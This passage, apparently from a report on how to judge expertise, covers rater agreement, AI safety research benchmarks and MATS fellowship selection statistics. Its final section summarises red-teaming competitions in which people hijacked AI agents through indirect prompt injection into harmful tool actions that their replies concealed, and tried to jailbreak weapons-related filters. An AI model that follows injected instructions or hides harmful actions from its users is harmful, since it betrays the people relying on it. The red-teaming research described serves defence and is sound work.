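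| Analyst | Subject quiz | AI quiz | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 52% | 49% | 60% |
| B | 69% | 83% | 33% | 75% |
| C | 88% | 22% | 73% | 67% |

Analyst B, who knew the most about AI, went from last place without AI tools to first place with them. Analyst C, who knew the most about banking, was the best without AI and did slightly worse with it. An organisation that tested these analysts without AI to fill a job that uses AI might have hired the wrong person.

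The example shows only that this could happen. The published percentages correspond to 33 of 44 questions answered correctly with AI for B and 34 of 51 for C, a difference small enough to be chance. The analysts' gains followed the same order as their AI quiz scores, but this is weak evidence that AI skills determine who benefits from the tool, because with three people, two unrelated rankings will match exactly one time in six. Botti and colleagues also say that three annotators are too few to generalise from.

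## How can expert judgement be assessed when there is no answer key?

Some questions have no answer key, such as whether a research proposal is worth pursuing or whether an objection to a philosophical argument succeeds. Evaluators can still check whether independent experts agree on them and whether each expert gives the same answer when asked again. These checks can expose unreliable judgements, but they cannot prove that a judgement is right, because experts may share a mistake and a single expert may repeat one.

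### Agreement among AI safety researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark to measure how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They could not find out which proposals would have led to good research, so they used researchers' preferences as ground truth and tried to keep only the preferences that other researchers would share.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience then judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Working alone, each researcher gave every proposal for the question an overall score from 1 (a typical AI-written idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and stated weak, medium or strong confidence for that question. The four then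 split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores.

The two pairs did not discuss the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could check each researcher's preferences against those of the two researchers in the other pair. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal when choosing between two for the same question, with the number of comparisons in brackets. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

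| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All judgements | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

The researchers' first judgements agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion did not raise agreement overall. Only judgements made with strong confidence after discussion agreed clearly more often than chance. Talking to a colleague may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded, but the evidence is weak because the 95% confidence interval for the rise from 59% to 68% runs from about −7 to 25 points, assuming the comparisons are independent.

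For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers made after discussion, with strong confidence, and with scores at least two points apart for the two proposals. They also compared proposals for different questions, and they limited each proposal to ten pairs because one would otherwise have appeared in 40. This left 92 pairs. The other researchers' scores favoured one proposal in 85 of them, and 77% of the labels for those 85 pairs matched that preference.

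Often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for one proposal with a different person's score for the other. This probably understates agreement slightly, because some people score more generously than others. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

### What does the filter select?

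The filter selects judgements without testing the people who made them. Researchers who often feel sure, or who use the whole scale, supply more of the labels. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, including 38 from one person, and four supplied none. The three may have been the best judges or only the least modest, since differences in people's confidence ratings partly reflect modesty. A high score on the benchmark therefore mainly shows that a model agrees with these three people.

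The filter may also favour easy pairs. A two-point gap can separate a typical AI-written idea from one that a research fellow might suggest over lunch. An organisation choosing among its five best proposals needs to make much finer distinctions, and the 77% does not show that researchers would agree on those. Among strong-confidence judgements about proposals for different questions, agreement was 64% without the two-point requirement and 79% with it.

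The samples are small too. When Baig and colleagues dropped surplus pairs at random instead of by their fixed rule, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. They also checked the effect of the confidence and score-gap requirements on the same judgements that produced the 77%, so agreement on new proposals could be lower.

Even high agreement would leave accuracy unknown. Suppose that two researchers each pick the better of two proposals with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

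agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If two equally accurate experts made independent mistakes, 53% agreement would mean that each is right about 62% of the time, and 77% agreement would mean about 87%. But experts' mistakes are seldom independent. If two researchers always prefer the proposal with a fashionable technique, they will agree on every pair in which only one proposal uses it, even if the technique is useless.

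### Why did the researchers disagree?

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used an AI model to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5%, it was unclear how fully the proposal answered the question. More careful reading, a literature search and clearer writing could therefore have settled up to 37% of the disagreements.

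Another 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and experiments might eventually show who was right. A further 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease of execution differently. Experiments can't settle these disagreements, but an evaluator could reduce them by telling everyone how much weight to give each quality. The remaining 19% had other causes.

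Some readers of the study objected that the researchers had too little time to form a considered opinion. Each researcher had 90 minutes alone with 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. Extra time would probably have prevented some misreadings and let researchers look up earlier work, but it would have done less to resolve differences in their priorities.

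### What does a model's low score mean?

The AI models that Baig and colleagues tested matched between 41% and 60% of the labels. The best, Fable 5, matched 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals for different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter on the 18 pairs for the same question. The researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models focused on this when both proposals addressed the same one. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A model can therefore score badly because it applies a different standard, even if it can recognise good research.

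Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Either these models judge proposals poorly, or the labels partly reflect the tastes of a few people, which a good judge need not share. A benchmark based on agreement with the labels cannot distinguish between these explanations.

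Some tasks can be scored by their results, which avoids the problem. On one such benchmark, by Jaffe and Sherburn, the best model beat the best human experts. This is compatible with the low scores on TASTE, because Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well people and models investigate a given problem, while Baig and colleagues asked which project was worth starting. The answer to that question may take years to emerge.

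### Do experienced professionals agree more often?

Experts also often disagree in fields older than AI safety. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as legal documents and engineering designs, without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. They agreed with one another about 71% of the time. In *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), doctors judged whether chatbots' medical answers met specific criteria, and agreed with one another about 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of criterion.

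These figures are higher than the 53% for the safety researchers' first judgements, probably in part because finished work is easier to judge than a plan. Comparing them with the final 77% would be misleading, because Baig and colleagues had by then removed most of the judgements on which people were unsure or saw little difference.

The wording of a question can matter more than the experience of the people answering it. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked three professional copy-editors to identify "slop", a popular term for low-quality text that seems AI-generated. The editors each had 15 to 30 years' experience and came from a pilot group of five. All three judged the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to search queries, first deciding whether each text was slop overall and then highlighting passages with particular faults.

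On whether a text was slop overall, the three pairs of editors had Cohen's kappas of −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The editors called an average of 36% of the texts slop. If each editor used the label at that rate, the pairs agreed on roughly 48% to 59% of texts, compared with 54% expected by chance.

The editors agreed much more about where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. This measure doesn't correct for chance, though, and two people who each highlighted half an article at random would still overlap a good deal.

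Measured agreement on particular faults depends heavily on the statistic used. Shaib and colleagues also used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and tends to give higher values when one answer is much more common than the other.

| Fault | Gwet's AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Bias | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Tone | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Repetitive or formulaic structure | 0.15 | 0.13 |

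An evaluator could call the editors' agreement about factual errors good or poor, depending on which of the two columns they chose. In both columns, the editors agree more about factual errors than about tone, which suggests that editors find it easier to agree on concrete faults. Shaib and colleagues had only three editors and no beginners to compare them with, too little to show whether long experience helps.

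### A few raters who check their work

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) relied on a few trusted raters and had them revisit their ratings. The dataset has 951 rated critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and five other people each rated fewer.

Cooper and colleagues chose to rate arguments because people find it easier to agree about an argument than about its conclusion. Philosophers may never settle whether the best action is always the one that produces the most good, but both sides can agree that an objection is weak if the text has already answered it. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how successfully it attacked its target, and also gave it an overall score.

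One text tries to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only describes what she believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The same raters gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, which identified the hidden moral claim in the premise that all her beliefs are true.

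Cooper and colleagues compared two sets of ratings by taking a weighted average of the differences between the scores, with half the weight on the overall score. An average of zero means the ratings are identical. The table compares three raters with GPT-5, the best model the researchers tested.

| Rater | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Rater's difference from Cooper's first ratings | GPT-5's difference |
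|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The human raters were between a fifth and a third closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. But the confidence intervals for Kastner and GPT-5 overlap, and much stronger models have appeared since these tests in September 2025.

Cooper and colleagues also tested how ratings changed with further thought. Four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of them. The group then met for seven or eight hours, about nine minutes per critique, compared with four minutes of discussion per proposal for TASTE. The raters agreed to change a score only if they found a reason in the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed. The dataset includes both the original and revised scores.

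Individual raters differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the meetings and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5 differed by 0.169, although the comparison slightly favours the human raters because their own scores are part of the average.

Much of the improvement may not require a group. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before the meetings, and this alone reduced the difference between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see AI models' ratings at the time, but she felt that they helped much less than looking again. An evaluator who can afford only one expert per item could therefore still benefit from having that expert recheck each judgement later.

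The meetings reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to 0.3 or less. Many had arisen because raters had interpreted a text differently or misjudged by eye the share of a critique's claims that were correct. Three large disagreements remained. One was about the meaning of a text, one about how convincing an imagined example was, and one about whether the text had already accounted for the objection.

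The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on a small group of raters. They collaborate and may share a philosophical outlook, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. AI models wrote about half of the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak. Raters can easily agree that a critique is bad, so agreement could be lower on a set of strong critiques.

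### Consistency on repeated items

An evaluator can test a single rater's consistency by giving them some items twice. The repeats should come weeks later and be mixed with new items, because the rater may otherwise remember the first answer. Repeating 15 proposals would have taken each of the TASTE researchers 90 minutes.

Having a rater judge the same pair of proposals twice can put an upper limit on their accuracy. If they reverse their choice, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. A rater who reverses 30% of their choices must therefore be wrong at least 15% of the time, whatever the right answers are. A low reversal rate doesn't show that a rater is accurate, because someone who never reverses a choice could still be wrong every time.

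AI judges can also be tested for consistency. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability that some models gave for one being better changed by up to 25 percentage points. The models that changed most tended to agree least with the researchers.

Consistency on its own is easy to achieve, since a rater can give every proposal a 3. In 2003, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that also requires a rater to distinguish between items. They called it the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, after themselves and the statistician William Cochran, who had suggested a similar ratio for comparing measurement scales. If a rater scores each item r times, the index is

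(r × variance of the items' average scores) / (average variance of the scores for the same item).

The numerator measures discrimination, or how differently the rater scores different items, and the denominator measures inconsistency. With enough items, a rater who answers at random will get an index of about 1, and a careful rater should get a much higher one.

Suppose four raters each score the same four proposals twice, on a scale from 1 to 5. Proposals A and B are good, and C and D are bad.

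| Rater | A | B | C | D | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5, 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 6.17 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Noncommittal | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| Erratic | 5, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0.46 | 3.88 | 0.1 |
| Consistently wrong | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 5 | 5, 5 | 6.17 | 0.25 | 24.7 |

The careful rater's average scores for the four proposals are 4.5, 4, 1.5 and 1, which have a variance of 3.08. Doubling this gives a discrimination of 6.17. The two scores for A differ by one point, as do the two for C, so each pair has a variance of 0.5. The scores for B and D do not change, so their variances are 0. The average of the four variances is 0.25, and 6.17 divided by 0.25 is 24.7.

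The noncommittal rater repeated their exact score for three of the four proposals, and the careful rater for only two. A simple count of repeated answers would put the noncommittal rater ahead, but the index correctly scores the careful rater far higher.

A real test would need more than four proposals, because someone who rated four proposals twice at random would get an index above about 6.6 one time in twenty, assuming that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The index also depends on which proposals the evaluator includes. A set with some excellent and some terrible proposals gives every competent rater a high index, so evaluators should compare indices only between people who rated the same set.

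The consistently wrong rater gets the same index as the careful one, despite ranking the bad proposals above the good ones. Something similar could easily happen in practice. In the forecasting tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, raters gave much higher scores to longer explanations, although length had almost no relationship with accuracy. A rater who scored explanations purely by length would discriminate between them sharply and give nearly the same scores a month later. Comparing that rater with other raters would not reveal the problem either if they also preferred long explanations.

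## Does a weak correlation among selected people mean the credential is useless?

An organisation that tests its applicants usually learns how well they perform only if it accepts them. Among those accepted, test scores may barely correlate with performance even if the test helped the organisation choose well. Selection data from MATS, an AI safety research fellowship with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, show how hard it is to tell such a test from a useless one.

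### The MATS selection data

The data come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 and hosted separately from the fellowship's own website. The methods notes mention a type of file used to give instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI probably did much of the work. The tables are a better guide than the written conclusions, which sometimes contradict them. For example, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, but its table shows the share falling from 44% to 35%.

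The best-known result concerns a coding test from the company CodeSignal. The table gives the figures from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with mentor ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

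The correlations compare people's rank order, not their exact scores. Mentors rated each fellow on skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the fellowship's mission. The table uses the overall rating.

The AUCs are poor evidence that the test measures anything useful. Coding scores were part of the application, so reviewers probably admitted high scorers partly because of their scores. The calculation also assigns a score of zero to applicants caught cheating, so the AUCs may partly reflect who got caught.

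The correlations with mentors' ratings are a better check, but each has a wide margin of error. Pooling them with Fisher's transformation, as for the Australian workshops, gives a correlation of −0.09 (95% confidence interval about −0.23 to 0.05), so fellows with higher coding scores clearly did not get much better ratings.

MATS also compared its own scores with an outside test. A language model graded the materials of applicants to its empirical research track in cohort 10, and MATS combined the grades into an application score weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical skills and 15% for soft skills. Anthropic and OpenAI, which jointly mentored some fellows, gave a five-hour research engineering test to some of the applicants who reached the last stage. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the application score and results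 on this test among 87 people, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. A new version of the coding test had a slightly higher correlation with those results, 0.15, but its interval also included zero.

A third test asked applicants to assess a research direction in a fictional scenario. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examined whether scores on this test predicted which applicants at least one group of mentors would put on its list of people to admit. Among 393 applicants, the AUC was 0.63 for this test and 0.62 for the application score. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so they might predict the outcome better together. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that using both raised the AUC to 0.67, although the gain could be chance.

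Mentors' choices are a weaker criterion than performance, and the mentors probably knew the results of the research test. The 24 applicants whom graders caught cheating scored about as well as the best honest group, but mentors listed only three of them. If mentors looked at the results before choosing, the AUC partly measures how much they trusted the test.

### Range restriction

Suppose that a test has a correlation of 0.30 with performance among all applicants. Measured in standard deviations from the average,

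performance = 0.30 × test score + everything else,

where "everything else" has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose that the organisation admits the top 10% on the test. Everyone admitted has a high score, so their scores are close together. If the original scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among those admitted is only 0.41. Differences in test scores now contribute 0.30 × 0.41 ≈ 0.12 to the spread in performance, but everything else still contributes 0.95. The correlation is the test's contribution divided by the total spread:

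0.12 / √(0.12² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.13.

The general formula, for a correlation r and a spread that shrinks to a fraction u of its original size, is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A study needs about 460 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13 at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 85 to detect the original 0.30. Few organisations admit 460 people in a year, so most would find no significant relationship and might drop the test, even though selecting on it still brings the gain of about half a standard deviation mentioned earlier.

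In *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, MATS's application score predicted whether mentors listed an applicant much better across all 1,683 empirical applicants (AUC 0.82) than among the 791 who reached the last stage (AUC 0.68). The first figure is too high because MATS used the score to decide who advanced, and mentors could not list anyone it had already rejected. The second is too low as a measure of how well the score separates applicants in general, because most of the weakest applicants had already been screened out.

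The effect on the coding test was milder because MATS did not select on that test alone. If coding scores and the overall judgement that decided admission both follow a bell curve, the AUCs and admission rates imply a correlation of roughly 0.36 to 0.54 between them. Selection would then narrow the spread of coding scores by only about 6% to 13%. If nothing else that MATS selected on were related to performance, a true correlation of 0.30 would fall only to about 0.28, and the 198 fellows in the three cohorts would almost certainly have been enough to detect it.

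### Correlations created by selection

The other things that MATS looked for probably were related to performance, though, and this can weaken a correlation much further or even reverse it. Suppose that applicants score 0, 1 or 2 for coding and 0, 1 or 2 for commitment to the mission, and that all nine combinations are equally common. Coding and commitment then have no correlation. An organisation admits everyone with a total of at least 3:

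| | Commitment 0 | Commitment 1 | Commitment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding 0** | reject | reject | reject |
| **Coding 1** | reject | reject | admit |
| **Coding 2** | reject | admit | admit |

Among those admitted, the weaker coders all have the highest commitment, while some of the strong coders have less. Selection alone created this correlation of −0.5 between coding skill and commitment.

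*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes how its writer got a place in the fellowship despite scoring 435 out of 600 on a coding test, which seemed low compared with scores other applicants had posted online. The writer had also co-written three research papers and believed a strong essay had led to the interview. If people with low coding scores get in only when they have other strengths like these, they may do as well as the best coders once they start.

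A formula shows how large the effect can be. Call the correlation between the test and the overall admission judgement a, the correlation between that judgement and performance b, and the correlation between the test and performance r, all measured among every applicant. Selection removes a share k of the variance in the overall judgement, about 0.83 when the organisation admits the top 10%. The parts of the test score and of performance that are unrelated to the judgement don't change. Among those admitted, the correlation between the test and performance is therefore

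(r − k × a × b) / √((1 − k × a²)(1 − k × b²)).

The subtracted term, k × a × b, can push the correlation below zero. If the organisation selects on the test alone, a is 1 and b equals r, and the formula again gives 0.13 for a true correlation of 0.30.

This could explain an odd pattern in the MATS data. Coding scores correlated at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 with mentors' ratings of mission alignment. MATS describes the correlations with individual ratings as small and inconsistent, but these three are all negative, and pooling them gives −0.25, with an interval from −0.38 to −0.11. If coding and mission alignment are unrelated among applicants and each correlates at 0.45 with the overall admission judgement, the formula gives −0.20 among fellows at MATS's admission rates, close to the pooled figure. Alternatively, strong coders who apply to MATS might actually care less about its mission. Data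 on fellows alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The outside engineering test may have a similar problem. Applicants with higher grades for mathematics tended to do worse on it, with an AUC of 0.34 for scoring above the median. Mathematical ability probably doesn't make people worse engineers. Instead, some applicants may have reached this stage because of their mathematics and others because of their engineering. The result could also be due to chance, since the analysis included seven predictors and 87 people.

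A test can correlate only weakly with performance among the people it was used to select and still be worth keeping. For example, an organisation might give applicants two unrelated tests that each have a correlation of 0.30 with performance, weight them equally and admit the top 10%. Among those admitted, each test would have a correlation of only 0.07 with performance, yet the group would perform 0.74 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If the organisation dropped one test because of that low correlation, the advantage would fall to 0.53 standard deviations.

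### Unreliable ratings

The mentors' ratings also measure performance imperfectly, which weakens every correlation with them. If the ratings were as reliable as the supervisors' ratings in Hunter's studies (0.60), the correlation of 0.13 in the example above would fall to 0.13 × √0.60 ≈ 0.10, and a study would need nearly 800 people to detect it.

Nobody knows how reliable the MATS ratings are. According to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings. This may be because fellows who are good at one thing tend to be good at the others, or because mentors form a general impression of a fellow that influences every rating (the halo effect). Either way, consistency among one mentor's four ratings doesn't show that a second mentor would agree, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between mentors.

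Differences in how generously mentors rate could matter a good deal, because most fellows have different mentors and the ratings are close together. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the median rating in cohort 8 was 7.25 out of 10, and that a quarter of fellows had 7.75 or more. A mentor who rates everyone half a point higher than other mentors do would therefore move a typical fellow into the top quarter.

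As a second measure of how well fellows did, MATS has reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these grades and mentors' ratings of the same fellows, or 0.13 when pooled. If both measured the same underlying quality, their correlation would equal the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so at least one would have a reliability of 0.13 or less. More likely, they partly measure different things, since a fellow can write an excellent plan and carry it out badly. A test that predicted one well might then have almost no relationship with the other.

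### Education and publication record

Several application features together predicted mentors' ratings better than the coding test did. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* fits a separate model for each cohort. All three models include the coding score, education level, and counts of the skills and topics the applicant seemed familiar with, practised in or expert in. The models for cohorts 8 and 9 also include reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

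The usual measure of such a model is R², the share of the variation in ratings that it accounts for. R² rises whenever a model has more features, even useless ones, because some will match the ratings by luck. With p useless features and n people, it averages p/(n − 1). The published figures do not allow for this. The last column of the table applies the standard adjustment,

1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1),

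treating the three counts as separate features.

| Cohort | Fellows | Features | Published R² | Expected from luck alone | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

MATS summarises these results as "less than 25%" of the variation in every cohort, but its own figures include 34% and 26%. The adjusted values are all below 25%, but the analysis did not make this adjustment. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* also gives inconsistent sample sizes for the first two models, listing 37 and 58 fellows instead of 57 and 67.

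The summary also understates how well applications predict performance when it treats 25% as very little. An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which is higher than the revised estimate for any hiring method discussed earlier, including structured interviews at 0.42. Even the adjusted value for cohort 9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, and all these figures describe people who had already passed a demanding selection.

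The model for cohort 7 excludes reviewers' scores and predicts no better than chance. This suggests that education, coding scores and counts of skills were of little use for predicting which MATS fellows would impress their mentors, although 57 people are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

The reviewers' scores seem to explain the difference between the cohorts. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests the four scores on their own and finds an R² of 0.16 in cohort 8 and 0.18 in cohort 9, or about 0.12 in both after adjusting for chance. The skill counts alone had R²s of 0.05 and 0.06, about what chance would produce. Reviewers who read the applications and judged the quality of the research therefore seem to have learned something that the skill counts did not measure.

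It is less clear how much of this comes from publications. MATS calls the reviewed publication record the most consistent predictor, but shows its separate contribution only in charts without margins of error. Reviewers judged the record rather than counting papers, so the result doesn't show that requiring a minimum number of publications would work. Part of the relationship may also come from reviewers scoring motivation, which mentors later rated again under mission alignment.

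An apparent link between applications and later publications is weaker evidence. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but it tested each model on the same fellows used to fit it. With only 21 people in cohort 8 and up to nine features, a model could look this accurate by luck.

### Should MATS drop the coding test?

MATS recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, and the evidence partly supports this. We can reverse the formula for selection on several traits to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation of −0.09 among fellows. The estimate depends on how well MATS's overall judgement predicted mentors' ratings, which nobody has measured.

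| Correlation between overall judgement and ratings | Likely correlation between coding and ratings, among all applicants | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

If MATS was good at choosing fellows, its coding test was probably more useful than it looks. But even in the most favourable row, a correlation of 0.30 with mentors' ratings is unlikely. These figures are rough because they assume bell curves and a correlation of 0.45 between coding scores and the overall judgement.

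The data provide much less evidence about whether the test identifies good programmers, because mentors rated fellows as researchers, and a fellow who codes slowly may still choose good experiments. An organisation that needs people to check AI-written software would want to know how many bugs they find, which MATS did not measure. The closest evidence is the correlation of 0.15 with the outside engineering test, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.36.

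In cohort 10, MATS let a few people through because of their coding scores, which gives some indication of what the test adds. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares 14 such applicants with the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced in the normal way. Mentors listed five of the first group and none of the second. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, but the outcome is again the mentors' choice, and they may have seen the coding scores.

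MATS has kept testing applicants. Its application page for the winter 2027 cohort describes a 20-minute reasoning test for all applicants and, for the empirical track, assessments of research taste and technical skill, with three to five hours for coding. The test has also changed. The applicant who scored 435 had to write evaluations of AI-generated outputs, which is closer to AI safety work than an ordinary programming exercise. The results for cohorts 7 to 9 may not apply to the new version.

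Studies of other selective programmes have found similar results, which are hard to interpret for the same reason. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American programmes that train doctors as researchers. They found that none of the applicant measures they examined predicted how students did in the programme or how much research they did afterwards, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths of students. But even the bottom fifth had been admitted, so the comparison cannot show how rejected applicants would have done.

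The most direct solution is to admit some people whom the test would have rejected. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes something close to this at a fellowship run by Yale's effective altruism group. For two years the organisers ranked applicants after interviews, and they found no evidence that the rankings predicted how engaged people later became. They then ended up admitting everyone they interviewed, and noted that this would later let them analyse the whole group of interviewees.

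## Who makes a good red-teamer?

Some red-teamers find far more failures than others, and effort explains much of the difference. No published study appears to link red-teamers' degrees, job titles or years of experience to how often they succeed. The work also requires knowing how to make an AI system misbehave and how to tell whether its output is dangerous, and one person may not know both.

### What does it mean when a red-teamer finds nothing?

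A red-teamer's success can be easy to verify, unlike many of the judgments that raters make. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken a specified harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, an AI judge also had to find that the agent's reply did not reveal it.

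Success is harder to define when the harm is in what a chatbot writes. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had three reviewers judge whether each of 1,000 attacks had worked. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring the same model outputs. The scoring method changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked safer.

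A failure to find anything is harder still to interpret. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a system is as likely as not to have a serious weakness. If a tester who would find it 90% of the time reports nothing, the probability that it exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If the tester would find it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%.

Even a good tester may need many attempts. In the hijacking competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 61% chance of finding nothing. With 1,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%.

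In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report a much larger test of filters meant to stop a model from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions. No one got more than six of the questions answered in as much detail as an unfiltered model would give.

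This is much better evidence than a few testers reporting nothing, because the participants had some skill. On the easiest question, more than 30 of their reports contained at least half the detail of an unfiltered answer. But half the detail was enough to earn a payment, so participants had little reason to try for more. The filters were also so strict that they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

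### Who finds the failures?

In the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to attack models far weaker than today's. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts, successful or not. Some workers produced many near-identical attacks because they earned more by finishing more tasks. Ganguli and colleagues therefore estimated each worker's effectiveness separately and found that some were much more effective than others.

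The hijacking competition took place on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, and its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues report that the top 50 people accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. The table shows the implied figures if the same 50 people led on both counts.

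| | Top 50 people | Other 414 people |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | about 4,780 | about 79 |
| Successes per person | about 152 | about 2.5 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Dziemian and colleagues say the concentration suggests that a small number of skilled participants had an outsized influence. Persistence could explain the figures just as well, since the top 50 seem to have succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else. The top participants could still have been more skilled, for example if they chose the hardest models.

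Differences between people are clearer in the attacks that worked most widely. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of very similar attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and four of these families each came from a single person. The largest family contained 63 successful attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

If a developer had hired 50 of the 464 participants at random, there is about a 63% chance that the group would have included none of those four people. Someone else might have made the same discoveries, but a developer with a small team can't count on it.

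In an earlier, larger Gray Swan competition, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). That is an average of about 900 attempts and 31 successes each. If activity was as uneven as in the later competition, very few participants were close to these averages.

### Does background predict success?

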